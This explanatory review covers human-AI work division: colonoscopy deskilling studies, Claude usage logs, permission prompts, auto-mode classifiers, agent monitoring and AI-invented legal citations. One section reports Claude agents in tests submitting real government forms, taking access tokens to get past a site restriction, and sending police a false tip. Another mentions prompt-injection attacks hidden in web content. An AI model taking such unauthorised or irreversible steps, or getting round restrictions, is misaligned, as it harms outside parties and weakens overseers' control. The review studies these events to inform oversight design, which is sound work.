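AI could improve screening while making doctors worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. Doctors there use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on.

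One study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study made a before-and-after comparison and had no control group of clinics without AI, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could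 lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for colonoscopies done with AI, lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had AI. Either the AI did not make up for the doctors' lapses, or something else, such as workload or a different mix of patients, reduced detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall.

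In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when AI takes over detection. They consider this harmful only if hospitals let doctors' unaided skills lapse, and recommend regular practice without AI. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say the study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They add that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

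### Later studies of lost skill

Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
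|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period, so a moderate change in their skill could have gone unnoticed.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. But this difference doesn't explain the results from Japan. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there also alternated, and their unaided detection did not decline over three years. They may have been improving with experience, which would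 hide a small loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers accept that studies of lost skill differ too much to settle the question.

When the AI gives its advice could also affect how well doctors keep their skills. The colonoscopy software marks growths while the doctor is searching, so the doctor can wait for the marks. PRAIM's safety net shows no alert until the radiologist has finished, so the radiologist still has to do the search. Delaying the advice might preserve skill better, but none of these studies tested that.

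### From mammograms to an assistant's work

Several features of screening make it suitable for selective automation. It produces huge numbers of similar images, so developers can set a threshold on old scans and check it on new ones. Cancer is rare, so an AI can clear more than half of the scans and still leave nearly all the detectable cancers to people. Dai and Singh's model supports using an AI gatekeeper for the same reason. Biopsies and later diagnoses also reveal many of the mistakes, including missed cancers. Automating the cases where the AI was confident brought a gain, as it did in the fact-checking experiment, but none of the three large mammography studies measured how the AI performed alone.

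Safety is also hard to prove when harmful errors are rare. The MASAI trial included more than 100,000 women but observed only about 175 interval cancers, too few to show whether AI reduced their number. A company that handles a few thousand invoices a year processes too few to detect a small rise in missed fraud.

Such a company could still copy parts of the method. It could run an assistant on its invoices without showing staff the results, as PRAIM did with the control group's scans, and count the problems staff find in invoices the assistant would have cleared. After automating those invoices, it could have people check a random sample. It could also copy the safety net by having the assistant object only after the employee has decided, and only when it is confident, and point to the line that looks wrong.

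*Augmentation or erosion?* separates finding things in images from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician assembles scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan. Much of what people ask an assistant to do is closer to open-ended reasoning than to reading a mammogram. Drafting a marketing campaign, for example, has no right answer against which to set a threshold, so the screening trials offer little support for automating that kind of work.

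## Usage logs and surveys of AI assistants

Researchers decide how people will work with the AI in an experiment or a trial, but in ordinary use people decide for themselves what to hand over, what to share and how closely to check the result. The companies that run assistants log this behaviour, and workers report in surveys how they would like to divide the work.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index counts

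The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Claude classifies samples of conversations, and Anthropic publishes the totals. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition, sorts conversations into five types and groups those types into automation and augmentation. The examples below are invented.

| Type | Example | Category in the index |
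|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Write up this expense claim" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | "The total is wrong, fix it" | Automation |
| Task iteration | "Let's work out how to explain the dinner" | Augmentation |
| Validation | "Have I put the taxi in the right category?" | Augmentation |
| Learning | "What counts as client entertainment?" | Augmentation |

In the index, "augmentation" means a style of use, not the measured gain that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Anthropic describes it as a preference for collaborating with Claude over delegating to it. If Claude teaches an employee a false rule about client dinners, the conversation still counts as augmentation. If an employee has Claude write the claim, then reads and files it, the conversation counts as automation even though the employee made the final decision.

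The split between automation and augmentation depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, followed automation patterns. The figure was about 50% on the Claude.ai website, where the augmentation share had risen slightly by February 2026.

### Which tasks people hand over

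The newest edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, also rates how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, from 1 (nothing) to 5 (an extreme amount). Claude decides least when it calculates, translates or answers factual questions, and most when it builds apps, websites, games and presentations.

This ranking does not match the split between automation and augmentation. Anthropic gives "Translate this document" as an example of an automated request, but translation is near the bottom for autonomy because the original text largely determines the translation. People can hand over a whole task that requires very little judgement. Someone who spends an hour refining a website with Claude is collaborating, but may leave Claude hundreds of small choices.

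The product seems to influence delegation as much as the task does. Claude Code is an agent that can edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Claude had more autonomy there than in the ordinary apps for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kind of work. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the ordinary apps and one prompt in Claude Code. The gap narrowed but remained when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same class of model. A task-based framework such as Afroogh and colleagues' grid would not predict this, since the task is the same in both products.

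Users took more turns in conversations about higher-paid work, and Claude wrote more per turn. Anthropic thinks this looks more like AI adding to people's work than replacing it. That may be right, but extra turns can also mean the user had to keep correcting mistakes.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). This division fits Parasuraman and colleagues' advice to set a separate level of automation for each function fairly well, although no designer told the users to divide the work this way.

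People who knew more about the task got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve. Sessions reached "verified success", meaning that the transcript contained hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher. This partly supports Tsim and Gutoreva's view that the AI's role should depend on what the person knows. But expertise and success were both rated from the same transcript, and a smooth session may make its user look more expert. Anthropic also can't tell whether anyone went on to use the code.

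### Approving, interrupting and asking

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user switched the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. The share was over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

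Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic attributes the difference to newcomers checking each step in advance, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this explanation. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but the next was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruption rates can't show how many harmful actions users missed.

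In the March edition of the index, people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely to delegate outright and more likely to refine work over several turns. This is compatible with the previous finding, which concerns a different product. A programmer may stop approving individual commands and still go back and forth over the result. Both findings compare different people, and those who dislike a tool tend to stop using it before they become experienced users.

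Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These were its commonest reasons for stopping:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
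| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude's most common question is which approach to take. Under Horvitz's method, that question would often be worth asking, and Claude should ask more questions on harder tasks if it is less sure about them. Anthropic warns that Claude may still be asking at the wrong moments. To find out, researchers would have to compare what happened after a question with what Claude would have done without asking, but a log records only what happened.

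### What people do with a permission prompt

By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) had reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of commands if two in 1,000 were dangerous.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands.

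| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. Most of these testers had the final say but hardly used it, like an employee who approves forty draft claims without reading them. The decline over a session also resembles the results of alarm experiments by Bliss and colleagues, in which people responded less when fewer alarms were genuine.

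The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no project of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic's article also doesn't give the rate at which auto mode blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a check that blocked every command would also stop every dangerous one. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through.

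Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with all permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or chosen not to be prompted again about shell commands. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there was none. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to prompting the user for permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

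People took more interest in Claude's plans than in its individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of requests. Users who rejected a plan may only have changed their minds, but they had read it. Together with the 70% share of planning decisions, this suggests that an assistant should ask its few questions about what to do and leave routine steps to an automatic check.

Companies also have reason to automate the checking because human attention is scarce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level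 tech jobs?*.

Anthropic's own research shows how little human review the monitoring of AI agents can involve. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor examined over a billion agent decisions on the company's main internal platform in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. Whether this is safe depends on what the unread transcripts contained.

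### When Claude should have stopped

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* and Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* give details of several of these cases.

| Situation | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A practice copy of a government form failed to load, or Claude closed it by accident | Submitted the real form |
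| Instructions told it to stop before the final submission of a form | Submitted it several times, expecting another confirmation page |
| It couldn't click through a local government's property map | Took access tokens from the site's settings file and queried the server directly |
| It was doing example tasks on a page about an unsolved murder | Sent the Philadelphia police a false tip |

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as "minimal". The police had marked the tip as spam, but they objected that two months passed before anyone noticed it and told them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House said AI companies must now notify those affected by such incidents.

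These cases expose a weakness in rules that tell an assistant to ask when it is unsure. The model that expected another confirmation page was wrong about the website, and such rules don't prompt a model to ask when it is confident in a mistake. The murder tip involved a different failure, in which Claude apparently treated a gap in its instructions as permission. They ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. With the property map, Claude met a restriction and looked for another route. That persistence is useful when the obstacle is a bug, but not when somebody put it there on purpose.

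A rule to stop before sending an outside party anything that can't be taken back would have stopped Claude from sending the forms and the tip, because it depends on the type of action and not on what Claude believed at the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules already call for special care before irreversible or destructive steps, so part of the problem is getting models to recognise such a step. Stopping also has to be a real option, but in an automated test with no person present, an assistant that has been told to finish has nobody to ask.

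Anthropic's October account lists cases but doesn't say how many times Claude met a restriction and stopped, so it can't be used to calculate how often this happens. Anthropic's February study rated only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions through the programming interface as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Mint also describes a July incident in which an unreleased model broke off an attack after identifying its target as a real organisation.

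### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Most of these figures come from one company, Anthropic, which sells Claude and decides what to publish. It has published some unflattering results, including the October cases. But it released the permission-prompt data to explain a change that also makes its agents more useful, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis on its logs. In a recent pilot, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic checked the proposals for legal risk and gave technical help, and says it did not steer the groups towards favorable findings.

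There is less evidence about other companies' assistants, and it covers slightly different questions. Anthropic's February study cites three works from 2025. Yang and colleagues analysed usage data from Perplexity, an AI search company, and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by people. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, which fits the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users.

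OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a mode that reviews actions automatically. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 5.83% of attacks hidden in web pages and other content succeeded against it, while none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The test compared the products' defences and did not measure whether Codex users read permission prompts more carefully than Claude users do.

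### Invented citations in court

Court decisions provide a record, not controlled by any AI company, of people accepting AI output without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a party relied on material that an AI had made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the list had about 712 decisions by late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. Vaquill AI (2026) reports that it had 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

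The total tripled in under ten months. More lawyers were using AI, and opponents and judges had learned to look for false citations, so the increase can't be attributed to carelessness alone. The list also includes people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a case. Nobody knows how many filings made with AI had their citations checked properly, so we can't calculate an error rate from the list. It also leaves out any invented case that nobody noticed.

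The list does establish that people accept AI output without checking it outside the laboratory, even when checking is easy and the penalty for not doing it can be severe. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute or so, which is far easier than judging a diagnosis. Accountability helped the students in Skitka and colleagues' simulated cockpit, but it has not been enough to make some lawyers check their citations, even though they answer to the court.

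The output of specialised software still needs checking. Legal research tools that draw on real documents gave false information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A program can confirm that a case exists, and Charlotin has built one that checks references, but it is harder to automate checking whether a real case supports the argument.

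### What people say they want

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, asked people how they would divide 100 tasks with an AI, from everyday chores to jobs that appear in research papers and the media. People could choose no AI, shared work led by either the person or the AI, or full automation. Lubars and Tan also measured four factors that might explain the answers: motivation (whether people want to do the task themselves), difficulty, risk, and trust in the AI to do the task.

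Survey respondents seldom wanted full automation and strongly preferred to lead, with the AI helping. Of the four factors, trust correlated most closely with how much they would delegate. This fits poorly with Afroogh and colleagues' grid, which is based on risk and complexity. However, the correlation doesn't show that raising trust would make people delegate more. The survey predates ChatGPT, so most respondents were imagining an assistant they had never used.

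For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and had AI experts rate what the technology could do. Workers welcomed automation for 46% of the tasks, often to free time for more valuable work. Both groups also rated human involvement on a five-level scale, from H1, where the AI does the whole task, to H5, where it can't proceed without a person's continuous involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the workers' most common preference in 47 of the occupations. Workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary.

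Comparing the two sets of ratings sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Experts think AI is capable | Experts think AI is not yet capable |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want automation | Automate now | Develop the technology |
| Workers don't want automation | Expect resistance | Low priority |

The right-hand column has probably shrunk since 2025, because AI has improved quickly. Workers' wishes may have shifted too, since some may have been reluctant because they doubted the quality of AI's work. Others may enjoy the work or fear for their jobs, and better models won't change that. Neither column measures whether people do the task better with AI or without it.

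The closest successor is a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and reported in the June edition of the index. It linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates of the share AI could do today that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year of work, and many said it lacked judgement and knowledge of the context. Over half hoped to be doing meaningful work in collaboration with AI in ten years' time, and just over half wanted it to take over the tedious parts, so some must have wanted both.

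Respondents whose sessions were more automated were more optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. They were as likely as others to say they learned more with AI. Anthropic notes that these self-assessments don't rule out a loss of skill, the possibility that the Polish colonoscopy study raised. Computer and mathematical workers made up about 30% of the sample and women 12%, so the sample represents keen users of one product better than it represents the workforce.

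Preferences stated in a survey can also differ from what people do when they are busy. Workers may want an equal partnership with an AI and still approve its fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it. In its survey, Anthropic compared people's usage with their expectations but did not ask which role they wanted the AI to have in each task. Researchers could use the same method of linking answers to logs to compare the control people want over a task with the control they exercise.
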